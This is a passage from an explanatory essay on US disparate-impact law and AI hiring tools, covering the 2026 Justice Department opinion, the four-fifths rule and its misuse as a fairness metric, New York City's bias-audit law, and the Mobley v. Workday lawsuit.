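Selmi also argues that disparate impact theory did damage by narrowing the idea of intentional discrimination. Once lawyers had a separate category for unintended effects, "intent" came to mean conscious hostility. Without that category, he thinks, courts might have treated subtler conduct as intentional, such as a manager's reliance on stereotypes about women. This is a guess about what judges would have done, and constitutional law gives some reason to doubt it. Courts have not adopted a broad idea of intent there, even though disparate impact has been unavailable since *Davis*. Selmi could reply that the contrast with *Griggs* influenced those judges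 too. If he is right about how narrow intent has become, a law that requires intent, such as the Texas AI Act, will cover very little.

### Lost cases and cases nobody brings

These figures don't measure how much harm hiring practices do. When a worker loses because the judge accepts the employer's reason for a practice, the practice goes on excluding the same people. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court upheld a promotion exam for firefighters in St. Louis despite its disparate impact. The ruling allowed the city to use the exam but did not help the candidates who had missed promotion.

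Some workers lose disparate impact cases because there are too few of them to show that a disparity isn't due to chance. Selmi cites a 1999 case against the city of St. Paul in which the court found statistics on ten people insufficient. Suppose five Black and five white candidates take a test, and two of the Black candidates and four of the white candidates pass. If the six passes were distributed at random, Black candidates would do this badly or worse about 26% of the time. With 500 candidates in each group and the same 40% and 80% pass rates, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The larger group could therefore use statistics to prove a disparity that the smaller group could not, even if the test were equally unfair to both.

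Many people never sue. A rejected applicant, like the rejected tenant in Colorado, sees one decision and not the pattern. A lawyer has less reason to take an expensive case when there are no damages to share. Selmi notes that the Justice Department and civil rights groups brought many of the early challenges to tests, but that the department later mostly stopped for political reasons and the groups brought far fewer.

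Court records can also omit the theory's successes. If an employer drops a bad test for fear of a lawsuit, or settles early, there is no judgment to record. Selmi doubts that this happened often outside written testing, because employers have little reason to settle claims that almost always fail. He may underestimate how often it happened, since he also says that many lawyers overrate such claims. A lost case is also not proof of an unremedied injury, since some workers added a disparate impact claim to their lawsuit and never developed it.

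Less public information about disparate impact may soon be available. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the reports that employers file on the demographic make-up of their workforces. A 60-year-old rule requires tens of thousands of private employers to file them every year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth calls the reports the government's most comprehensive source of workforce demographic information. Because they count employees and not applicants, they can give reason to suspect that a hiring test has a disparate impact but cannot confirm it.

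The EEOC also sues less often than it used to. The law firm Littler counted about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, close to the previous year's number. That figure covers every kind of discrimination and reflects the commission's priorities and budget as much as employers' behaviour.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

President Trump rejected much of disparate-impact liability in Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission applied them. On 9 June the office answered that they were not.

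Its argument begins with the rule that government may not discriminate by race or push private employers into doing so. Nearly every hiring requirement disadvantages some group. If an employer can be liable for the resulting gap regardless of its motives, it has a reason to close the gap by making decisions based on race, as New Haven did when it threw out its exam results. The government would then be causing employers to make racial decisions that the Constitution forbids the government itself to make.

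When a statute has two possible meanings, lawyers generally prefer the one that avoids a conflict with the Constitution. The Office therefore treats disparate impact under the 1991 Act as a way of detecting hidden intent, and does not conclude that the Act is void. In its view, a large gap that the employer can't sensibly explain suggests that someone intended it, and the employer should be liable only in that case. The Office relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a similar limit into the Voting Rights Act.

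The most important of the Office's three limits on liability concerns business necessity. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job. An employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office supports this standard by citing *M'Culloch v. Maryland*, an 1819 ruling in which the Supreme Court observed that "necessary" often means no more than useful.

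Workers must also show, from their first court filing onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. Finally, they must prove that an available alternative would leave a smaller gap and serve the employer just as well, taking account of cost. An alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable is not enough.

The last two limits have some basis in existing law. *Wards Cove* required a specific cause, and the 1991 Act mentions alternatives. But under the Act, as the Office itself describes it, an alternative matters only after the employer has justified its practice, when it gives the worker another chance to win. The Office makes proof of an alternative a condition of any liability, so even a worker challenging a pointless test would have to come up with a better one.

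The limit on business necessity is even harder to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power required a diploma and an aptitude test, both of which are on the Office's list of requirements it presumes to be job-related. The vice-president's belief that they would improve the workforce could easily count as a "helpful" business purpose. The Office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. That may justify the result, but the Supreme Court gave a different reason. It accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and held that this was no defence.

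The Office makes a stronger case against the *Uniform Guidelines*. An employer that validates a test by comparing scores with job performance must document 34 "essential" items, including statistical measures that few small firms would understand. Validating a test that samples the work requires 19 items, and validating a test for a trait requires 25. The Office also objects that employers often can't tell whether they need to validate a practice until they have compared applicants' results by race, so race enters the review of nearly every practice. However, counting results by race does not change who gets the job. An employer can respond to a gap by looking for a better test, without adjusting anyone's score.

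How many employers respond with quotas is a factual question, which the Office answers mainly with court opinions and legal scholarship. Its chief example is New Haven, though the Supreme Court found that the city had no good reason to fear liability. The Office argues that this shows how strong the pressure on employers is. Selmi's figures suggest that employers have little to fear in court, though employers may not know that.

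The opinion covers race, sex and the other traits in Title VII. It does not address age discrimination, because a different statute covers it and the Constitution treats age differently from race. If a hiring program rejects too many Black applicants and too many older ones, the Office's three limits apply only to the racial disparity.

### The reply from former EEOC leaders

On 1 July, former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises the rebuttal.

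They deny that Title VII was ever only about motive. Since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities, which is language about effects. They also object to the presumption that hiring procedures are job-related, which they think contradicts the statute and would encourage employers to use criteria they have never checked. The wording of the 1991 Act supports this objection, because it requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is related to the position in question.

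They argue that the Supreme Court has long enforced the rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact side by side without finding a conflict with equal protection. They accuse the Office of relying on Scalia's lone concurrence in *Ricci* and ignoring how the majority had reconciled the two rules. This goes somewhat too far, because the *Ricci* majority expressly left the constitutional question open, and in the 2015 housing case the Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity might raise serious constitutional questions. Still, that warning does not go nearly as far as the Office's rule, since the 1991 Act already lets the employer justify the disparity.

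The former officials also argue that *Callais* is different because it concerned legislators who had deliberately used race to draw electoral districts. They say the Office offers no evidence that the established rules push employers into racial decisions. They also warn about AI, calling disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems exclude people without good reason. Under the Office's reading, an employer could use a screening tool without validating it against the job's requirements.

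### What the agencies have withdrawn

The Justice Department had begun to abandon disparate impact before the opinion. In December 2025 it removed the theory from its rules for programmes that receive federal money (Elletson 2025, *DOJ Scrubs Disparate Impact From Enforcement Regulations*). Those rules come under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which Congress has never amended to cover unintended effects, so the department had stronger legal grounds for this change than it has under Title VII.

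The EEOC withdrew two old documents on voluntary affirmative action on 30 June 2026. By the end of October it had also revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. The Office had criticised the commission's advice on background checks in its opinion.

Withdrawing the *Uniform Guidelines* is more complicated, because four agencies adopted them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which took over much of the Civil Service Commission's work, cited the June opinion when it removed references to them from the rules for federal hiring. The change took effect on 31 July, but federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed hiring procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

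The Labor Department repealed the rules for federal contractors that it had issued under an executive order President Trump revoked in January 2025. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* dates the repeal to 26 October 2026. The trade publication HR Daily Advisor notes that the repealed rules included the department's version of the guidelines.

In October 2026 the EEOC had still not finished its own withdrawal of the guidelines. It had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. The commission is dealing separately with the guidelines' record-keeping requirements. On 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional,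 another part of the government renewed approval for collecting records under them until June 2029, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026).

Even after a final withdrawal, employers sued over a test would still have to prove that it is job-related, though they would lose the government's instructions for doing so. The EEOC acknowledges that under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so its advice on what counts as discrimination never had the force of a statute.

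### What remains in force

Congress has not amended the 1991 Act, and the Supreme Court has not overruled *Griggs*. Husch Blackwell points out that the Office's opinion does not bind federal courts, and that workers can still sue under Title VII whatever the government decides to enforce. State and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which go further. The firm advises employers to keep following the established rules.

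A judge could still find the Office's reasoning persuasive, and the Supreme Court could adopt it. Enforcement now depends more on private plaintiffs, who cannot get damages for disparate impact and succeeded in at most a quarter of the cases in Selmi's sample. So an employer might reasonably conclude that using an unlawful test carries little risk.

### One test under five rules

Suppose a warehouse company gives every applicant a vocabulary test and hires everyone who passes. Each year 100 white and 100 Black people apply, and 60 white and 30 Black applicants pass. The manager sincerely believes that people with a good vocabulary follow safety notices better. The company has never checked, and the available evidence on whether high scorers do the job better is evenly balanced. The rejected Black applicants sue and can show that the test caused the gap.

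| Rule | What decides the case | Is the test lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, as the lower courts ruled in *Griggs* | The company did not intend to discriminate | Yes |
| 1971, *Griggs* | The company cannot show that the test is related to the job | No |
| 1989, *Wards Cove* | The applicants cannot show that the company's reason is inadequate | Yes |
| 1991, Civil Rights Act | The company cannot prove business necessity | No |
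| 2026, Office of Legal Counsel | The test is plausibly helpful | Yes |

In every row, the test, the manager's motives and the evidence are the same, and 30 more Black applicants would have been hired each year if they had passed at the white rate. The answer changes between 1989 and 1991 only because Congress moved the burden of persuasion, which decides the case when the evidence is balanced.

Suppose the applicants find another test, which asks people to read real safety notices. It costs the same, predicts performance equally well, and passes 60 white and 50 Black applicants. If the company refused to adopt it, the applicants would win under the 1991 Act, even if the company proved that the vocabulary test was job-related. They would probably still lose under the Office's opinion, because the Office says that only irrational or arbitrary practices can create liability.

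If the company used AI to score the answers and an AI law required it to report any "unlawful" impact, its duty would depend on which row of the table applied. In 2026 its lawyers could cite the Office's opinion as a reason not to report the gap, but a court hearing a private lawsuit over the same test would still have to apply the 1991 Act.

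## The four-fifths rule as a measure of harm

With a fixed numerical threshold, the warehouse company could decide whether to report its gap without predicting how a court would rule. Employers, software developers and auditors often use the four-fifths rule for this purpose. It requires only a count of who applied and who got through. But it is an incomplete way to assess harm, because it measures only the relative size of a gap between groups, and people can lose jobs unfairly in ways that hardly change the result.

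### Where the 80% came from

California's Fair Employment Practice Commission published the earliest known version of the rule in 1972. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official reason for the figure, but they quote an account of the drafting that attributes the rule to two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test, but the commission's staff could not carry one out, so they settled for simple division. Some drafters wanted a cut-off of 70% and others 90%, so they chose 80%.

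Federal officials who monitored government contractors adopted the rule in a 1974 memo, and four agencies included it in the *Uniform Guidelines* in 1978. The EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year at the time, by one estimate, and needed a way to choose among them.

Under the guidelines, if the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat the gap "as evidence of adverse impact", their term for disparate impact. They will generally not treat a smaller gap that way. But a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual mix of applicants. If an employer has kept no records and the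 group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer an adverse impact from the missing data.

In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies added that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. Employers had to validate a test only if it had an adverse impact, so a ratio below four-fifths led to further questions but did not mean that an employer had broken the law. The EEOC is now withdrawing the guidelines, but the rule is also built into software and auditing practice.

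To apply the rule, an employer works out each group's selection rate and then its *impact ratio*:

> impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing each of the last three rates by 60% gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian ratio is below 0.80, so only that gap suggests adverse impact.

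### Four employers and their ratios

Suppose four employers each use a screening tool on two groups of applicants.

| Applicants in each group | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | Fails |
| 10,000 | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | Passes |
| 1,000 | 96% | 90% | 0.94 | Passes |
| 100, chosen at random | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | Passes |

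The smallest employer fails because it chose three people from group B and five from the other group. One more person from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.80, which passes. If the employer had given out the eight places by lottery, group B would have received three or fewer about a third of the time.

Statisticians compare a gap with its *standard error*, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. For two groups of sizes *m* and *n* and an overall selection rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*)). For the smallest employer, this is √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.22. The gap is 0.20, less than one standard error. Courts often use a 5% cut-off for statistical significance, which corresponds to a gap of about two standard errors.

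The employer with 10,000 applicants in each group passes the four-fifths rule, but its gap of five percentage points is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the tool had selected group B at group A's rate, it would have selected 500 more people.

The third employer rejects 4% of group A and 10% of group B. People in group B are therefore two and a half times as likely to be rejected, but the ratio doesn't show this because it compares acceptance rates. The same happens with the landlord's tool in the Colorado example. It accepted 70% of Black applicants and 85% of white applicants, so it rejected Black applicants twice as often. But the ratio is 0.82, so the tool would pass if the rule applied to housing.

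The four-fifths rule can also flag very selective employers for small differences in hiring rates. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points.

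The last tool in the table picks people at random and, on average, gets a perfect score. If half of each group could do the job, the tool will typically reject 25 capable people from each group of 100 and pass 25 who can't do the work. Because it treats both groups equally badly, comparing their selection rates won't reveal the harm. Discrimination law usually doesn't cover this harm either, just as it didn't cover the landlord's mixed-up files.

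### Connecticut v. Teal

An employer with several hiring stages also has to decide whether to measure the gap in selection rates at each stage or only at the end. The final rates can look fair even when one stage excludes one group much more than another, as in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent supervisors, they first had to pass a written exam. All four failed and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from the list of those who had passed, using what an appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme.

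| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed it | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The promotion figures come from the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, and the numbers who passed come from the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument. The two sets of figures are consistent. The gap in exam pass rates is nearly four standard errors, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Among those who passed, the state promoted 42% of the Black candidates and 17% of the white ones. By the four-fifths rule, the final totals would have indicated adverse impact against white candidates, whose promotion rate was 59% of the Black rate. That gap, however, is less than two standard errors.

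The state argued that the final result was a complete defence. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects "any individual", so an employer can't defend excluding someone at a biased stage by pointing to others of the same race who succeeded. The Court did not decide that the exam was unlawful. The state could still try to show that the exam measured skills the job needed.

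Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that because the four employees had used group figures to prove their case, the state should be able to use group figures to answer it. This is a reasonable objection to the majority's emphasis on individuals, since a claim of disparate impact always begins with a group. But only the exam figures concerned the stage that had excluded these four people, and they gained nothing from the later promotions.

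The agencies had been more lenient in the *Uniform Guidelines*. They usually would not act against one stage if the whole process had no adverse impact, though they acknowledged that a rejected person could still sue. An employer with a good final ratio could therefore avoid an investigation and still lose in court. The difference matters for AI hiring tools because many of them only do the initial screening. If recruiters later correct the imbalance, the final figures give little information about the people the tool removed.

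### How a rule of thumb became a fairness metric

Courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as decisive. In 1988 the Supreme Court noted that the rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Many computer scientists, however, came to use it as a definition. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) traced this change in a technical report, which Watkins and Chen later expanded into their 2024 paper with the same title.

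They concentrate on a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which said that a data set "has disparate impact" if

> Pr(yes | minority) ÷ Pr(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

Here Pr(yes | minority) is the share of the minority group that receives the good outcome. The formula resembles the guidelines, but Watkins and Chen list several changes in meaning between the two:

- A low ratio was "evidence of" adverse impact in the guidelines and became the definition of it. This leaves out everything an employer could say in reply.
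- The agencies wrote the rule for employment decisions, and the metric applies to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, such as a loan or bail. Federal fair-lending regulations don't mention the rule when they deal with disparate impact.
- The guidelines compare each racial or ethnic group separately. The metric divides people into two groups, which can combine several minorities with very different results.
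- The guidelines use the group with the highest rate for comparison, and the metric uses the majority.

The last change can reverse the result. Suppose a tool selects 70% of Asian applicants, 60% of white applicants, who are the majority, and 50% of Black applicants. Under the guidelines, the ratio for Black applicants is 50/70, or 0.71, which fails. Compared with the majority, it is 50/60, or 0.83, which passes. The guidelines and the formula also differ at the boundary, where a ratio of exactly 0.80, like that of the Hispanic applicants in the agencies' example, passes under the guidelines but fails under the formula.

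Watkins and Chen show how to fix some of the arithmetic, by comparing every group with the highest-scoring one and reporting the worst ratio. But a better ratio would still omit most of the legal analysis. Someone has to choose the right population for comparison, which for firefighters in Brooklyn might be the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Someone also has to choose a statistical test, and in one San Francisco case two experts disagreed because they had used different ones. The court must then determine what caused the gap and consider the employer's reasons. In 2021 a federal court in Iowa held that an employer could not defeat a claim just by satisfying the four-fifths rule.

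The metric spread through toolkits, software packages that developers use to check their models for bias. By February 2022 developers had downloaded four of these more than 600,000 times in total. The documentation for one, Audit-AI, wrongly called the 80% ratio "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, gave a "pass" to any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and applied the same range to other measures, such as how often a model wrongly flags people in each group. Microsoft's Fairlearn used neither the name "disparate impact" nor the threshold. At least one data scientist looked for a threshold there, found none, and took the 80% from IBM's toolkit.

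Watkins and Chen fear that companies will treat a pass as proof of compliance, and that developers will adjust their data until the ratio passes without finding the cause of the gap. Several toolkits include a technique for doing this. Their fear is plausible, but they have no data on whether anyone has been worse off as a result. They also concede that Feldman and colleagues chose the 0.8 figure only for convenience of notation, and that it is hard to prove that the 2015 paper led to the toolkits. Their strongest point is the narrower one that the software uses a legal name for something that isn't a legal test.

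### Building a tool to pass the test

Raghavan and Kim are more concerned with when people use the test. Investigators and courts apply it to decisions an employer has already made about real applicants, whereas a developer uses it before anyone has applied and can keep changing the hiring tool until it passes.

Developers commonly build a model, compare the groups' selection rates, remove data that contribute to a gap, and repeat. Researchers have also automated the process with software that searches for the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8. Either method may produce a fairer tool, but a developer can also improve the ratio without making the tool fairer.

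One way is to change the people in the test data. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. The developer adds 40 very well-qualified women to the data, and the tool selects 35 of them. It has now selected 70 of 140 women, or 50%, and the ratio is 1.0. The tool itself hasn't changed, so it will treat real applicants as it did before.

An honest developer can also get the wrong answer. A tool that selects groups at equal rates among applicants in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Some tools search a website's profiles and recommend ten people to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the developer must decide whether to compare those ten with everyone on the site, with people in the same industry, or only with people who have the right qualifications. Each choice may give a different ratio.

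Most hiring tools also produce scores, and the ratio depends on where the employer sets the pass mark. A developer could find a mark that equal shares of men and women reach, even if most of the highest scorers are men. An employer that interviews everyone who reaches the mark would then interview equal shares of men and women. But a recruiter who phones people in order of score and stops after filling the job would mostly speak to men.

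Psychologists who design employment tests have also long looked at impact ratios in advance. According to Raghavan and Kim, these psychologists usually weigh the ratio against how well the test predicts performance, and try to understand why a gap exists. When a computer searches for a model that meets a fixed ratio, the developer may never learn which alternatives the computer rejected.

Companies also have a legal reason to design for the test. If a tool produces no significant gap on the measure that courts use, a rejected applicant may be unable to start a disparate impact case, and the employer never has to justify the tool. Henry Chambers, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell in 2024, adds that this can hurt employers too, because a developer who concentrates on the ratio may neglect the tool's ability to find good workers. Raghavan and Kim describe these incentives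 but don't estimate how often companies act on them.

### The defence of a simple screen

Raghavan and Kim still want courts and auditors to compare selection rates. Such comparisons don't require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which an employer can almost never find out. For example, an employer can see whether the people it hired stayed for two years, but not whether the people it rejected would have.

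Comparing selection rates also doesn't rely on records of past performance, which may be biased. Suppose managers have long given women worse reviews than they deserved, and a developer trains a tool to predict reviews. The tool may seem accurate for both sexes because its low scores for women match the managers' reviews. A comparison of selection rates would still show that the tool selects women less often, giving someone a reason to ask why.

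The pressure to pass can also do some good. Developers can often build several models that predict about equally well but differ greatly in how many people they select from each group. A company worried about its impact ratio has a reason to look for the model with the smallest gap, and may lose little or no accuracy by choosing it.

A test of statistical significance used in place of the ratio would flag some gaps that few people would want investigated. If a million people in each group applied and the tool selected 50% of one group and 49.8% of the other, the gap would be almost three standard errors, but the ratio would be 0.996. Courts therefore consider both the size of a gap and the likelihood that chance produced it. Using both would correct the results for the smallest and largest employers in the table above, but neither measure would catch the tool that chooses at random.

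The four-fifths rule requires only division, so in the 1970s it made sense as a screen for agencies with many complaints and few statisticians, as long as they did not treat its result as final. Watkins and Chen point out that statistical software and training are now much easier to obtain, which weakens this reason for using the rule.

### Measures that count capable people

Raghavan and Kim would add three measures to the comparison of selection rates when a tool is audited before use. All three use the actual outcomes of the people in the training data, which a developer usually has and a court does not.

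*Predictive validity* is how well the tool identifies people who go on to succeed. A tool that chooses at random would do badly on this measure.

*Differential validity* is a difference in the tool's accuracy between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group is capable of doing the job, and the tool selects 50 men and 50 women. Of those selected, 45 men and 30 women are capable. The impact ratio is 1.0, but the tool rejects 5 capable men and 20 capable women.

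*Subgroup calibration* shows whether the same score means the same thing for each group. If the tool gives each applicant in a set a 70% chance of staying for two years, and 70% of the men but 85% of the women stay, the tool underrates the women.

These measures come closer to measuring injury than the four-fifths rule because they count the capable people a tool rejects. But unlike selection rates, they will be biased if the records of who succeeded are biased, and they can mislead if future applicants differ from the people in the data. Raghavan and Kim would therefore require companies to document how they defined success and conducted the audit. They would also let people sue over a tool that has passed, because immunity from lawsuits would give companies a strong reason to manipulate the audit.

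If a law used these measures as a threshold, someone would still have to decide how many extra rejections of capable women are too many, because mathematics can't determine that. Watkins and Chen recommend a smaller change, in which computer scientists stop calling the ratio "disparate impact" and leave the legal conclusion to lawyers.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City made impact ratios part of an AI law without setting a minimum passing ratio. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests a hiring or promotion tool for disparate impact. Since July 2023, employers have had to comply with the yearly audit rule. They must also notify applicants. Mayuga (2025), commissioner of the department that enforces the law, explained in testimony on the *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* that employers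 must also make information about the audit public.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ratio is calculated differently for tools that select people and tools that score them. If a tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then divides that share by the highest group's share. A scoring tool that places half the men and half the women above the median therefore gets a ratio of 1.0, even if men get nearly all the top scores and the employer interviews only the top 5%.

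The auditor must report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The required ratios do not cover age or disability. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.30 would not break Local Law 144, provided the employer published the ratio. The employer could still be liable under discrimination law, and publishing the ratio might help someone sue.

#### The search for audits

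In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and gave them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from those that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices employers sent only to applicants.

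| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. But Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the others were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers could use the same tool, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit.

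Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one. The employer might use no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the figures may differ for shops or warehouses.

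Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. However, auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a financial reason to withhold such audits, because the law's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

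Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

The reported ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this mattered, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each group's ratio as if all the missing applicants belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure was 28%.

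Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little historical data, and at least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores. Such scores will usually produce ratios close to 1.0, regardless of the tool's effect on real applicants.

#### The state's audit of the city

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

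The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but many never reached it. When state auditors phoned the city's general helpline about AI hiring tools, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem, while the state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

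The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the Comptroller's audit as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement. Better enforcement would lead more employers to publish their ratios, but Local Law 144 would still not require an employer with a very low ratio to change its tool.

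## Mobley v. Workday and the limits of discrimination law

New York City's hiring law can make an employer publish a bad impact ratio, but only discrimination law can make a company change its tool or compensate rejected applicants. The most important attempt to do this is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California against a company whose software many employers use to handle job applications.

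Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a disability. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every one turned him down. Some rejections came outside business hours and within an hour of his application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. Each employer had rejected him only once, which proves very little. If there was a pattern across a hundred employers, Workday's software was one thing they had in common. He alleged discrimination based on race under Title VII, age under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and disability under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

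### How a software company became an agent

These statutes mainly bind employers, and Mobley was not applying to work for Workday. A judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not give enough facts to bring Workday under the statutes. In his second complaint, Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting him that April.

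In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She let the disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that it was an agent. If the law had required intent, as the Texas AI Act does, the case would probably have ended with that ruling.

Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and the age and disability statutes have similar wording. An agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control, with the agreement of both. Judge Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent, because its customers had handed it a traditional part of hiring, including the rejection of applicants. In her view, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

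She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer used one to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone above a cut-off, the employer would be breaking the law, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be its agent, because the employer alone had chosen the criterion. So the more of the judgement a vendor's product supplies, the more exposed the vendor is to discrimination law.

The theory is weakest on control, since employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that under the general law of agency an employer only needs the right to control an agent, even if it seldom uses that right. Employers can switch off Workday's features, override a result or cancel the contract. Human agents also exercise professional judgement that nobody supervises.

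Chang thinks the theory can also survive the federal government's retreat from disparate impact. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the words "any agent" are in Title VII itself, and courts give such words their ordinary legal meaning regardless of the EEOC's view. This answers the argument about deference well, but it doesn't settle whether employers control software they cannot inspect, and no appeals court has yet reviewed the theory in this case.

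### From one applicant to 15,000

Under the age statute, workers can sue together in a *collective action* if they are "similarly situated" and each chooses to join. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally approved a nationwide collective in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). It is open to people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

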